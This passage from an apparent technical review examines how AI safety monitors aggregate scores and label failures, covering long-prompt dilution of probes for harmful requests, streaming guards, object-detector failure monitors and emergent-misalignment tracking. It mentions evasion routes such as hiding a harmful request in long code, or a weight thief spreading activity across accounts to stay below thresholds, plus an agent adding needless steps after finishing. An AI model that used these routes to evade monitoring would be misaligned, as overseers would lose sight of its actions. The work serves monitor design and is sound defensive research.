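- **Mean:** add up all the scores and divide by the number of tokens.
- **Maximum:** use the highest single score.
- **Moving average:** compute *m_j* = α × *s_j* + (1 − α) × *m_(j−1)* at each token and use the highest *m_j*. With α = 0.5, the newest token counts for half, the one before it for a quarter, and so on.
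- **Attention weighting:** use a weighted average, where the monitor learns which tokens should count most.
- **Consecutive flags:** raise an alarm only if several tokens in a row score above the threshold.

Kramár and colleagues tested several such rules in their probes for cyberattack requests. They used short prompts to train the probes listed here and set the thresholds. They then tested the probes on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens and consisted mostly of harmless code. In the long attacks, the harmful request came before, after or between the pieces of code.

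| Rule | FPR, short ordinary prompts | FPR, long ordinary prompts | Miss rate, short attacks | Miss rate, long attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention weighting | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Moving average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Maximum (20 learned scores, added) | 1.12% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Highest attention-weighted average in any ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |

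The probes differ in more than how they combine tokens, but the effect of length is clear. A harmful request of 1,000 tokens makes up about 0.1% of a 900,000-token prompt, so it hardly changes the mean. Attention can give the request more weight, but the small weights on hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens still add up. According to the paper's text, attention weighting causes too many alarms on long inputs, but in its main results the attention probe raised no alarms on long ordinary prompts and missed most long attacks.

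Taking the maximum avoids this dilution, but any harmless token can then set off the alarm. One probe's false-alarm rate rose from 1.12% to 82%, which is the increase that the formula for at least one alarm predicts when about 150 independent short prompts are joined end to end. The rate for another probe that used maximums rose only from 0.3% to 7.8%, so the problem varies a good deal between probes.

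With a ten-token window, one odd token has less influence than under a maximum, and harmless text elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute a suspicious passage. *PGuard* (2026) scores only once every few tokens for a similar reason, that risks usually appear across phrases or passages. Training the attention probe on long prompts also worked, with 1.2% false alarms and 1.3% misses on them, but made training 22 times as expensive.

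Dilution can occur in much shorter texts. If five tokens in a 500-token conversation are five times as surprising as the rest, the average rises by only 4%. This limits detectors based on average perplexity, such as the one Feng and colleagues tested. Adding that detector to the guard raised recall on extreme flattery from 49.9% to 58.6%, but lowered recall on pretended tool success from 0.6% to 0.1%.

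Taking the maximum has the opposite weakness, because it misses small signs that add up. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) describes an agent that finished adjusting a computer's volume in four steps and then kept going with plausible-looking checks. No single step was bad enough to trigger an alarm, but the monitor added up the small deviations and raised one at step six.

The rule can also change once a response is complete. In the *TRACE* (2026) tests, the monitor Kelp uses the highest token score so far while the model is writing, but only the last token's score when judging the finished response. It can therefore raise an alarm partway through and still pass the complete text. TRACE's own monitor uses a cumulative risk that never falls.

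If people have labelled only whole responses and developers copy the label "unsafe" to every token for training, the monitor learns that a harmful response's innocent opening is dangerous. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) instead gives more weight in training to the tokens that the monitor already scores as risky. This reduces the opening's influence in harmful responses and suppresses the isolated high scores that cause false alarms in safe ones.

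#### Requiring several flags in a row

Requiring consecutive flags should greatly reduce false alarms if errors are independent. Suppose a safe text has 1,000 tokens and each has a 1% chance of a false flag. At least one flag is almost certain, but the chance of two in a row is about 9%, and the chance of three in a row is about 0.1%.

*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard that judges the text so far at every token. The test used 2,935 unfinished pieces of a model's reasoning, with GPT-4o's judgements as the correct labels. The last two columns follow from the reported precision, which implies about 340 safe texts and 2,590 unsafe ones.

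| Flags required in a row | False alarms | Misses | FPR | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 104 | 904 | 30% | 35% |
| 3 | 92 | 942 | 27% | 36% |
| 4 | 88 | 949 | 26% | 37% |
| 5 | 81 | 990 | 24% | 38% |

Requiring five flags in a row instead of two removed 23 false alarms and added 86 misses. The reduction in false alarms is small because neighbouring judgements cover nearly the same text and usually agree, so five flags in a row are much weaker evidence than five independent ones.

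The official setting of two has a precision of 94.2% in Zhang and colleagues' test, but only because 88% of the test texts are unsafe. If only 1% of texts were unsafe, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 2%. Zhang and colleagues keep this setting and argue that its high precision means few false alarms. It may suit their purpose of collecting unsafe reasoning for training, but it would be unusable for blocking ordinary traffic.

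### Do larger units make a monitor more accurate?

An early comparison suggested that false-alarm rates depend on the unit being labelled. In *SoK*, a survey of defences against jailbreaks, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) sorted guards into token, sequence and session level and measured false alarms on harmless prompts, including 1,000 that sound toxic. One version of SelfDefend, which they class as token-level, flagged 22.1% of the toxic-sounding prompts. WildGuard flagged more than 10% when it read only the prompt (sequence level) and less than 5% when it also read the model's response (session level). The survey attributes this drop to the extra context.

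That result is weak evidence about long conversations, because a "session" in this comparison was mostly one prompt and its response. A harmless response can show that an alarming prompt was innocent. The three session-level guards gave no protection against X-Teaming, an attack that adapts over several messages. It succeeded against Llama-3-8B 91% of the time with no guard and 95% to 96% of the time with one. The models are now old, but the comparison still shows why designers should choose what a monitor reads separately from what it labels. Claude Code's classifier, for example, reads all the user's messages and labels one action.

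The same guard can have very different error rates when the unit changes. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran guards after every sentence of a response and counted a false alarm if a guard flagged a safe response at any point. On responses that included written-out reasoning, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard each had an F1 above 95% when they judged the complete text. When they ran after every sentence, each flagged about 45% of the safe responses.

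Repeated chances to raise a false alarm explain part of this, since the responses Yu and colleagues used to measure delays averaged 16 chunks of about a sentence each. The guards were also designed to judge finished text, and an unfinished answer can look worse than the complete one. Qwen3Guard's streaming version, built to judge unfinished text token by token, flagged only 12.6% of the same safe responses. It had fewer false alarms than the standard version on all five benchmarks, but it also caught fewer unsafe responses within six sentences, so its threshold may simply be higher. Small units don't have to produce more false alarms if developers train and calibrate the monitor for units of that size.

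### Matching the unit to the response

Designers should count errors in the unit that the alarm affects.

| What the alarm does | False alarms to count | Misses to count |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks one action | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions that run |
| Cuts off a response | Safe responses cut off at any point | Unsafe responses that reach the user |
| Stops a session or hands it to a person | Safe sessions with any alarm | Unsafe sessions with no alarm in time |
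| Suspends an account | Innocent users suspended | Abusive users who keep access |
| Slows a vehicle | Needless slowdowns per hour | Hazards without a slowdown |

A report of a per-session rate should also include the typical session length, because a 5% FPR over ten actions is very different from 5% over 1,000. For the vehicle, 50 flagged frames in a row may cause only one slowdown, so counting flagged frames would exaggerate the nuisance.

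Claude Code's response to an alarm depends on the unit being labelled. An alarm about a single action blocks that action. When a subagent (a helper given part of the task by the main agent) finishes, the classifier reviews its whole history of actions, and an alarm only adds a warning to the results. A false alarm is more likely over a long history, and discarding the subagent's results because of one would waste a lot of work.

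*CURA* (2026) tested a monitor for agents that operate a computer, with the threshold set to flag at most 10% of successful runs. Stopping every flagged run, the harsher response, cut the share of tasks fully solved from 80.3% to 72.3%. Handing those runs over instead avoided the drop.

Attackers can also choose how to spread their activity. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers a thief who hides a model's stolen weights in its ordinary output. The thief could hide them in every token sent to one user, in the first token sent to many users, or in everything one processor produces. No single rule for combining scores suits all of these, so the security team has to decide whether to act against a request, a user or a machine, and over what period to add up the evidence. If it adds up evidence only by user, a thief can stay below the threshold by opening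 more accounts.

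## Why can an all-or-nothing safety label mislead?

After choosing the unit, designers must decide what its label records. They usually choose an all-or-nothing label, which marks a unit unsafe if anything in it failed and safe otherwise. Zimmermann and colleagues trained their camera monitor, Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction (KGFP), on this kind of label. Their results show how useful it can be and how much it leaves out.

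### How KGFP predicts a missed person

KGFP monitors YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, on photographs from the public COCO dataset. The photographs come with human-drawn boxes around objects, so a program can compute the labels by comparing YOLOv8's boxes with the human ones. A person counts as missed if no detection with a confidence of at least 0.5 sufficiently overlaps the box drawn around them.

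The monitor works in these steps:

1. It takes YOLOv8's internal features at three scales, which suit small, medium and large objects.
2. DINO, a vision model trained on images without human labels, summarises the same image in 768 numbers.
3. KGFP merges the three sets of features and relates them to DINO's summary with an attention mechanism.
4. Two small networks then produce two lists of 64 numbers, one based on the detector's features and the other on DINO's summary.
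5. Training makes the two lists similar for safe images and opposite for unsafe ones. YOLOv8 and DINO themselves don't change.
6. In use, the cosine similarity of the two lists is the safety score. The threshold of 0.843 is the one at which 5% of the safe validation images set off the alarm.

The design is meant to fail safely. Two random lists of 64 numbers usually have a similarity close to 0, far below 0.843, so an image that either model processes poorly should set off the alarm.

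### What the results leave out

KGFP's main result comes from 2,693 ordinary photographs containing 10,777 people. YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people overall and 84.5% of those in the images that KGFP accepted.

KGFP only rejects images and doesn't find any of the missed people, so the improvement is hard to judge without knowing how many images it rejects. A monitor that accepted one easy photograph and rejected all the others would reach a person recall of 100%. The paper doesn't report the share of images that KGFP rejects or the share that are unsafe.

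The two recall figures imply that the rejected images contain at least 24% of all the people in the test set. YOLOv8 can't have detected more people in the accepted images than in the whole test set, so the accepted images contain at most 76% of the people (64.3/84.5). The rejected images would contain exactly 24% only if YOLOv8 had missed every person in them. If it found 30% of the people in the rejected images, those images would contain 37% of all the people, and if it found half, they would contain 59%. An operator who has to stop a vehicle or call a person for each rejected image would want to know the actual share.

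Zimmermann and colleagues also tried KGFP on six unfamiliar kinds of image without changing the threshold.

| Kind of image | People found, all images | People found, images KGFP accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoons | 13.2% | 19.3% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 29.5% |
| Paintings | 29.7% | 36.2% |
| Handmade objects | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| Tattoos | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Average | 29.1% | 34.2% |

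The paper's conclusion reports a person recall of 85% on both ordinary photographs and new kinds of image, but its results contradict this. On the new kinds, KGFP's recall averages 34.2%, and even the best result is 71.4%. A standard method for spotting unfamiliar images averages 32.8%, almost as high.

KGFP still had an AUROC of 80.3% on these images, down from 92.9% on ordinary photographs, even though the images it accepted contained about two undetected people for every detected one. This is possible because AUROC measures only how well the monitor ranks images. When the detector misses 71% of people, there are few safe images to accept, and any unsafe image the monitor accepts may contain several missed people. The safe-failure design evidently didn't reject enough unsafe images.

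Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the all-or-nothing label "may be too coarse for some applications". They suggest predicting how many people were missed or where they are.

### One missed person counts as much as twenty

KGFP's label treats an image as equally unsafe whether the detector missed one person out of twenty, all twenty, or the only person present. A monitor can therefore flag most of the unsafe images while overlooking most of the people the detector missed. Suppose a test has 100 unsafe images. The detector missed one person in each of 90 images and 20 people in each of the other ten, so it missed 290 people in total. A monitor that flags only the first 90 images catches 90% of the unsafe images, but those images contain only 90 of the 290 missed people.

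| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Images flagged with one missed person | 90 of 90 | 30 of 90 |
| Images flagged with 20 missed people | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Recall, counted in images | 90% | 40% |
| Missed people who are in flagged images | 90 of 290 (31%) | 230 of 290 (79%) |

A developer who compares only image-level recall would choose monitor A, which lets through 200 of the 290 missed people.

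Researchers have studied this problem under the name multiple instance learning, in which a training label applies to a group of items and a group is positive if any item in it is. *On Classification with Bags, Groups and Sets* (2014) points out that the best classifier of groups is often not the best classifier of individual items. *Multiple Instance Learning* (2016), a survey of the field, gives an extreme example. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of the items in every negative group gets all of those groups wrong, even though it is right about 99% of their items. In a positive group, one correct detection is enough to get the group right, whatever errors the classifier makes on the other items.

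An "unsafe" label also carries less information than a "safe" one. "Safe" means the detector found every annotated person in the image, while "unsafe" means only that it missed at least one, without indicating who or how many. If the detector found 19 people and missed one, most of the monitor's input for that "unsafe" image comes from successful detections, and the monitor has to learn during training which part of the image led to the label.

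### Almost every crowded image is unsafe

The more people an image contains, the more likely the detector is to miss at least one. The table shows the share of images that would be unsafe if misses were independent, at YOLOv8's recall in the KGFP test and at the recall of a much better detector.

| People in the image | Unsafe at 64.3% recall | Unsafe at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 5% |
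| 4 | 83% | 19% |
| 10 | 99% | 40% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 64% |

The KGFP test images contain four people on average. If every image had exactly four, about 83% of the images would be unsafe. The true share is probably lower because the number of people varies between images. If half of the images had one person and half had seven, the average would still be four, but only 66% of the images would be unsafe. Misses also tend to occur together, for example when many people are far away, which lowers the share further.

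A label that applies to almost every image is of little use, because if the alarm stops a vehicle, even a perfect monitor would stop it in nearly every busy street. How often the label applies also depends on the detector's settings. YOLOv8's recall of 64.3% counts only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5. Including less confident boxes would reduce the misses but add false detections.

Designers can keep the base rate down by counting only the failures that matter. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) monitored a detector that finds road users with lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances. They counted a frame as an error only if the detector missed a road user within 50 metres ahead of the vehicle and 5.5 metres to either side. Road users counted as detected if the detector placed a box within three metres of them, with a confidence of at least 0.1. With this label, 918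 of 6,019 test frames (about 15%) were errors.

The narrower label is more relevant to driving, but it didn't produce a good monitor. The best version had an AUROC of 70.4%. To catch 95% of the error frames, it had to flag 75.9% of the other frames. That works out to about 18% of its alarms being correct, barely more than the 15% it would get by flagging frames at random.

### A monitor can learn to detect crowds

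Because crowded images are so often unsafe, a monitor can get good results just by recognising crowds. Take the example in which half of the images have one person and half have seven, and the detector misses each person independently. A monitor that flags every seven-person image has a recall of 73%, an FPR of 7% and an AUROC of 83%, even though it has no information about which people the detector missed. Person recall in the images it accepts is 64.3%, the same as without a monitor.

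This example is a reason to value person recall, which Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor raised by 20 percentage points on ordinary photographs. But the monitor could have achieved that gain by detecting crowds. People in real crowds are often small or partly hidden, so the detector probably finds a smaller share of them, and rejecting crowds would then raise person recall too. None of the paper's comparisons includes a monitor that simply counts people.

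Yatbaz and colleagues found a sign of the same problem in their lidar data. They tried a simple monitor that raises the alarm when the detector's highest confidence score is low. Its AUROC was 43.6%, worse than chance, so frames with misses tended to have higher maximum scores. Their likely explanation is that error frames contain more objects, which makes at least one very high score more likely. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of only 56.4%, so the cue is weak here.

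A developer can check whether a monitor only recognises crowds by comparing it with a plain count of detected objects. A stricter test is to measure AUROC separately for images with similar numbers of people, where such a monitor would do no better than chance.

#### Other accidental cues

A binary label can also depend on something unrelated to safety. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, examined benchmarks that ask whether a user's request is safe in the situation shown in a picture. In one benchmark, the unsafe pictures happened to be larger. A rule that labeled a picture unsafe if its longest side exceeded 640 pixels was right in 82.3% of cases. Of the seven commercial models they tested, only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 88.4%. On a corrected set of pictures, the rule did no better than chance.

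The same study found that scoring only the final verdict can hide a model's ability to tell dangerous pictures from safe ones. In one pair of pictures, a user asks for camera settings to photograph trains, once from above a rail yard and once while standing on the track. Qwen3.5-2B put the probability of danger at 8.5% for the first and 26.9% for the second. It ranked them correctly but called both safe, because neither passed 50%. Barrios and Barrios compared how often models rank such pairs correctly with how often they label the pictures correctly. For the two models that ranked best, a better shared threshold would close 32% to 45% of the gap between those two rates. Most of the rest came from overlap between the scores of safe and dangerous pictures, which no shared threshold can fix.

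### Averaged scores hide individual misses

An alternative to the any-miss label is to grade the detector's overall performance on each image. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020) did this with mean average precision (mAP) in *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*. Average precision combines the share of objects in one class that the detector finds with the share of its boxes that are correct, and mAP is the mean over the classes. Rahman et al. labelled an image a failure if its mAP fell below a cut-off, then trained a monitor to predict these failures from the detector's internal features.

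A label based on a cut-off for mean average precision (mAP) covers mistakes that the any-miss label ignores, such as a box around a pedestrian who isn't there, and distinguishes a small error from a complete breakdown. But an average can hide a critical miss. Suppose an image contains nine cars and one pedestrian, and the detector finds every car perfectly but misses the pedestrian. Average precision is 100% for cars and 0% for people, so the mAP is 50%, and the image counts as a success if the cut-off is 40%. If another image contains ten pedestrians and the detector finds nine with no other mistakes, average precision for people is about 90%, and almost any cut-off would pass the image.

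Another weakness of the cut-off is that the designer decides in advance what share of the detector's test images fails. Rahman and colleagues set the cut-off at a chosen percentile of those images, so if the designer chooses 10%, the worst tenth count as failures whether the detector is excellent or terrible.

Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, chose the any-miss label for driving images because averaging can mask individual missed objects. Their monitor combines features from four layers of the detector, and its AUROC ranged from 71.6% to 91.2% across two detectors and two datasets. Their reasoning is sound, but they didn't train the same monitor on both any-miss and averaged labels and compare the number of missed people, so the results don't show which label leads to a safer system.

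#### Averages have a crowd problem too

Rahman and colleagues expected crowded scenes to be harder for the detector, so they tested whether a higher number of confident boxes predicted failure. On KITTI, a collection of driving images, the AUROC was 12.8% with one version of the detector and 11.0% with another. Values this far below 50% mean that the count strongly predicted failure in the opposite direction, with the detector most likely to fail on images with few confident boxes.

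Reversing the count gives AUROCs of 87.2% and 89.0%. The recommended monitor, which used the detector's internal features, reached 90.2% and 84.6%, so the reversed count would have beaten it for one of the two detectors. On BDD, a more varied collection of driving images, the monitor was clearly better, at about 80% to 82% compared with 63% for the reversed count. When the team trained the detector on one collection and tested it on the other, the reversed count fell to between 50% and 62%. A monitor that had learned to rely on the count would have lost most of that advantage in a new setting.

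There are two likely reasons for the reversal. Missing the only object in an image reduces the image's score to zero, whereas missing one of twenty hardly changes it. The count also includes only objects that the detector found, so missing many objects lowers the count. Whatever the cause, any-miss labels bias a monitor against crowded images, while averaged scores can bias it against sparse ones.

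### False alarms that the labels create

A test can count a monitor's correct alarm as false because the label is wrong or measures something other than what the monitor is meant to detect. The any-miss label is especially sensitive to missing annotations. If both the annotators and the detector overlooked a person, the image counts as safe, and flagging it counts as a false alarm.

Such omissions are common in the datasets behind KGFP and LFA. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had experts look for unlabelled objects in random samples of images. The original annotations left out 13.1% of the objects in COCO and 41.5% of those in KITTI. The KITTI figure includes regions that the dataset's makers deliberately marked as "don't care", and both figures include objects other than people. Most of the missing objects were small, partly hidden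 or in dense groups, and detectors tend to miss such objects too.

Faulty labels can greatly inflate a measured FPR. Suppose 1,000 test images are labelled safe and a monitor flags 50 of them, for an FPR of 5%. If 30 of the 1,000 actually contain an unlabelled person whom the detector missed, and the monitor flags 24 of those 30, only 26 of its alarms are false. The true FPR is 26 out of 970, or 2.7%. A designer who wants an FPR of 5% could therefore lower the threshold and catch more failures, but wouldn't know this from the measured FPR.

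How much this matters depends on which objects are counted. When Penquitt and colleagues considered only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class was clear to most annotators, the missing boxes in COCO fell from 44% of the original number of boxes to 7%. A tiny figure in the background may be irrelevant to a vehicle's safety, and a label that includes it would cause unnecessary alarms.

It can also be a mistake to blame false alarms on missing annotations. Keser and Knoll show two false alarms from KITTI and attribute them to missing labels. In one, the detector had found distant vehicles that the annotators hadn't labelled, and in the other, an unlabelled bicycle. But if the detector found these objects, adding their labels wouldn't make either image a failure under the any-miss label, so both alarms would still be false unless the detector had missed something else.

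#### Labels for whole images, decisions about objects

A label can also mislead when it covers a whole image but the monitor judges each detection separately. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*, He, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied filters that remove detections of unfamiliar objects. A standard test set contains 1,852 images that are supposed to show only unfamiliar objects, so every detection that passes the filter counts as an error. The researchers ran a detector that recognises more than 500 kinds of object and found familiar objects in 104 of the images. When the filter correctly let through a familiar object in one of these images, such as a car, that counted as an error.

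Only 5.6% of the images had this problem, but they contained 220 familiar objects, about 13% of everything the tested models detected. The wrong labels raised the reported "FPR at 95% TPR", which here means a miss rate, by 9.9 percentage points in one test and 5.6 in another.

The opposite error affected the images that were supposed to contain only familiar objects. Using another detector's predictions, He and colleagues estimate that 16.5% of the images in one such collection and 8.7% in another contained something unfamiliar. When a filter correctly removes one of these unfamiliar objects, the removal counts as a false alarm, so a designer who limits false alarms to 5% has to make the filter more lenient.

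#### A narrow label for a broad task

The clearest example of a mismatch comes from tests of language models as judges of factual accuracy. These judges aren't safety monitors, but they make the same kinds of error. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) planted a false claim in a set of source passages and had models answer questions from the altered text. Other models, and sometimes the same one, then compared each answer with the original passages and flagged any factual error. But the label recorded only whether the answer repeated the planted claim.

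Three judges checked each answer, giving 1,087 verdicts on answers labelled as avoiding the planted claim. In 209 of these verdicts the judge flagged an error, which counts as a false alarm under the label, so the false positive rate was 19%. A human reviewer checked 25 of these apparent false positives and confirmed none as a false alarm. Two had the wrong label, one was unclear, and in the other 22 the judge had spotted a different, real error. One answer avoided the planted claim about the US Securities and Exchange Commission but credited the agency with an accounting change that another body had made.

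The reviewer worked alone and chose cases from particular groups, so the result can't be extended to all 209. Even in a random sample, finding none in 25 would be consistent with a true share of up to about 12%. But the review still shows that 19% is a poor estimate of how often the judges were wrong. A developer who retrained the judges on these labels would teach them to ignore real errors.

Reviewers can find such problems with little effort by checking a sample of apparent false positives by hand. They should also check apparent misses, since only six of the nine that Selvam and Ghosh's reviewer examined were genuine.

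### When a binary label is a good choice

Sometimes one failure calls for the same response as several. If a machine must stop whenever its detector misses someone in its path, it doesn't matter whether the detector missed one person or five. The any-miss label then matches the monitor's decision exactly, provided the label covers only people in the danger zone.

Binary labels also work well for training. In the KGFP test, three methods trained only on safe images raised person recall by about one percentage point. A classifier that used the safe and unsafe labels but only DINO's summary raised it by about five points, and KGFP, which used the labels and the features of both models, raised it by 20. Replacing KGFP's cosine similarity with an ordinary classifier lowered person recall by only 0.8 points, so the labels and the combination of features seem to matter much more than how KGFP computes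 its score.

Yatbaz and colleagues correctly add that predicting an averaged quality score doesn't settle whether to raise an alarm. But a monitor doesn't need yes/no training labels to make that decision, because a designer can put a threshold on a predicted number of misses just as easily as on a probability.

Saving labelling effort is a better reason to use an all-or-nothing label for text than for images. A reviewer can often decide whether a long conversation contains anything harmful faster than they can find and grade every harmful passage. For object detectors with annotated images, the comparison that produces the any-miss label already identifies each missed object, so developers can record the number of missed objects and their sizes and positions without extra labelling. They can still train the monitor on the binary label and use these details to check how many missed people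 it fails to flag.

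## Can a monitor predict how many failures will be missed?

Designers can train a monitor to predict a number instead of a yes or no. The obvious choice is the expected miss count, which is the average number of failures in a unit given the monitor's input. For a camera image, this is the number of people the detector overlooks, averaged over images the monitor cannot distinguish. For an agent's session, it is the average number of dangerous steps. No published monitor for object detectors appears to predict this count directly, so the argument for using it relies on arithmetic and on monitors that predict related quantities.

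If *p_i* is the chance that the detector misses person *i*, then

expected miss count = *p_1* + *p_2* + … + *p_n*.

As with false alarms in a session, clustering doesn't affect the average number of missed failures, but it does affect the chance of missing at least one. A monitor learns to predict that chance from any-miss labels, which record whether any failure was missed.

### Two rankings of the same images

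| Image | People and risk | Expected misses | Chance of any miss | Chance of ten or more misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One person, missed 50% of the time | 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| B | 20 people, each missed 10% of the time, independently | 2 | 88% | 0.0007% |
| C | 20 people, all missed together 10% of the time | 2 | 10% | 10% |

The chance of any miss puts B first, then A, then C. The expected count puts B and C level, well above A.

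The any-miss ranking is right when one failure does all the damage or calls for the same response as several. For example, the machine must stop whether its detector misses one person in its path or several. The count is right when each failure adds harm, as when a drone searches a flooded town for survivors and each person its detector misses goes unrescued.

The choice matters most when the operator can't reject everything suspicious. Suppose there are 300 images, 100 of each kind, and people have time to recheck 200.

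| | Any-miss ranking: recheck A and B | Count ranking: recheck B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted images with a miss | 10 | 50 |
| Missed people in accepted images | 200 | 50 |
| Images rechecked although nobody was missed | 62 | 102 |

The count ranking saves 150 more people but accepts five times as many unsafe images.

If the operator limits needless rechecks instead of all rechecks, neither ranking is quite right. By the reasoning behind the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the monitor should flag the images for which rechecking avoids the most misses per needless recheck. Dividing each image's expected count by the chance that the image is safe gives 1 for A, about 16 for B and about 2 for C. B and C no longer tie, because an alarm on C is needless nine times out of ten.

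### Averages hide rare disasters

B and C have the same expected count, but only C is at all likely to produce a disaster. If missing 20 people at once is worse than missing two people on ten occasions, the average understates the danger of C.

A tail measure corrects this by using only the worst outcomes. One option is the chance that misses exceed some limit, as in the last column of the first table. Another is the average number of misses in the worst 5% of outcomes, which financial risk managers call expected shortfall. It is 1 for A, about 5 for B and 20 for C. For either measure, the monitor must predict how likely each number of misses is, which is harder to learn than the average because disasters are rare in the training data. All of these measures treat every miss as equally harmful, so designers may still need to give more harmful misses more weight.

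### Training a monitor to count

The standard method for predicting counts is Poisson regression. The monitor outputs a positive number λ for each training image, and training minimises

λ − *k* × log λ,

where *k* is the number of people the detector actually missed. Over many similar images, this loss is lowest when λ equals the average of *k*. That holds even if the counts don't follow a Poisson distribution, so the method can learn the right average for both B and C.

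The distribution does matter if designers use λ to work out anything other than the average. A Poisson distribution with an average of 2 implies an 86% chance of at least one miss, which is close to the true 88% for B but far from the true 10% for C. A monitor can avoid assuming a Poisson distribution by predicting separate probabilities for zero misses, one miss, two to four misses and so on.

The alternative is to predict a probability for each item and add up the probabilities. This suits agents, whose steps are easy to list. It is harder for object detectors because, as Yatbaz and colleagues point out, a missed object may leave no candidate detection. The monitor could sum over the boxes that the detector rejected for low confidence, but a person for whom the detector never produced a box would add nothing to the total. The monitor could instead divide the image into a grid and predict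 the number of misses in each cell.

Training a monitor to predict a count makes it even more likely to learn to recognise crowds. In the KGFP test, the detector missed 35.7% of 10,777 people, or about 1.4 per image. That is roughly 0.56 missed people for each person it found. Multiplying the number of people found by 0.56 would therefore give the right total of missed people for the test set, but it wouldn't show which crowds the detector handled badly. A learned monitor should have to predict misses more accurately than this rule does.

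#### Checking the predictions

To check calibration, designers group held-out images by predicted count and compare each group's average prediction with the average number of people missed. Images with predictions near 2 should average about two missed people each. Clustered misses make this check much less precise. With 1,000 images like B, the standard error of the average is about 0.04 people, but with 1,000 images like C it is about 0.19.

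Overall calibration is not enough. A monitor that predicted 1.4 for every image in the KGFP test would be calibrated overall but useless for choosing between images. Designers also need to check calibration separately for groups such as crowded and sparse images, or day and night, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

#### Turning a count into an alarm

Suppose an operator will tolerate 100 missed people per 1,000 images. The designers sort 1,000 validation images from the lowest predicted number of missed people to the highest and accept them in that order until the predictions add up to 100. The last accepted prediction becomes the threshold, and in use the monitor flags every image above it. This method flags the fewest images of any that keep the expected total within the limit.

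They should then count the people actually missed in the accepted images. If the predictions contain random errors, the images with the lowest predictions will include many that the monitor underestimated, so the true total will tend to be higher than the predicted one.

A designer who can put a price on errors can use the expected-cost rule instead of a cap. If an alarm prevents all the harm in an image and costs the same whether or not it is correct, it is worthwhile when

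expected miss count > cost of an alarm / cost of a missed person.

### The nearest existing monitors

The closest work to a miss counter is *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (Becker, Weiss and Hübner, 2026). Its monitor uses the internal features of YOLOv10-Nano, a small object detector, for a single unlabelled image. It predicts the detector's recall at every confidence threshold, along with its precision and number of false boxes per image.

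The training data consisted of COCO photographs degraded in 17 ways, including noise, blur and fog. Each image was labelled with how well the detector found people across its whole condition, so the monitor learns how the detector performs in heavy blur, for example, rather than how many people it missed in a particular blurred photograph. Using one predicted threshold for each condition worked as well as choosing a threshold for each image.

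An operator could estimate the number of misses from predicted recall, but the method fails when the detector finds nobody. If the detector finds nine people at a predicted recall of 60%, there are probably about 15 people in the image, so it missed about six. If it finds nobody, the same calculation gives zero misses however low the predicted recall, so an image in which it overlooked everyone would appear safe.

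Becker and colleagues used the predictions to adjust the detector instead of raising alarms. Compared with a fixed threshold chosen on undamaged images, choosing a threshold for each image to maximise F1 raised recall from 51.2% to 56.6%. It also raised false boxes from about 0.15 to 0.33 per image.

In the closest experiment to limiting expected misses, the aim was to find as many people as possible with no more than 0.1 false boxes per image. With the raw predictions, the false-box rate exceeded this limit in about ten of the 18 conditions. After calibration on labelled validation images, it stayed within the limit in all 18, and average recall was 46.2%, compared with 43.8% for a cautious fixed threshold. A cap on predicted misses would probably need the same calibration, which still doesn't guarantee that the limit will hold in conditions unlike those tested.

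#### Predicting loss or quality

Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Verification for Visual Deep Learning Systems With Loss Prediction*, argue that monitors for unfamiliar images should predict the watched model's loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is. They found that the best alarm threshold for one kind or severity of change may not suit another, and that a yes-or-no answer is too coarse for practical use. They trained a simple statistical model on artificially altered images, then tested it on natural differences between datasets. For a model that outlines polyps (growths that doctors look for in medical images), the predicted loss was off by 5% on average, equivalent to predicting the overlap between the model's outline and the true one to within about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

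That is an accurate prediction, but overlap measures area, not the number of polyps. An image might contain a large polyp and a small one that makes up 3% of the total polyp area. A model that outlines the large one perfectly and misses the small one would still have an overlap of 0.97. The monitor could predict this score exactly without showing that the model missed a polyp.

Predictions of detection quality over time have a similar weakness. *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (2020) goes further than the pass-or-fail monitor of Rahman and colleagues by dividing the range of possible scores into equal bands and predicting the band for a sliding window of images. Because quality fluctuates from one image to the next, averaging over the window reduces false alarms, but it can also hide a complete failure in a single image.

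#### Predicting a rate of bad answers

*Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-developed example for language models. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as harmful medical advice, also makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. The monitor checks saved copies of a model during such training and predicts the percentage of its answers that are misaligned. Multiplying this rate by the number of answers gives the expected number of failures, such as 60 in 1,000 answers at a rate of 6%.

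The method has these steps:

1. Before training, the team finds directions in the model's activations that correspond to seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking.
2. Every ten training steps, it runs 115 neutral prompts through the model and measures how far the average activation has moved along each direction.
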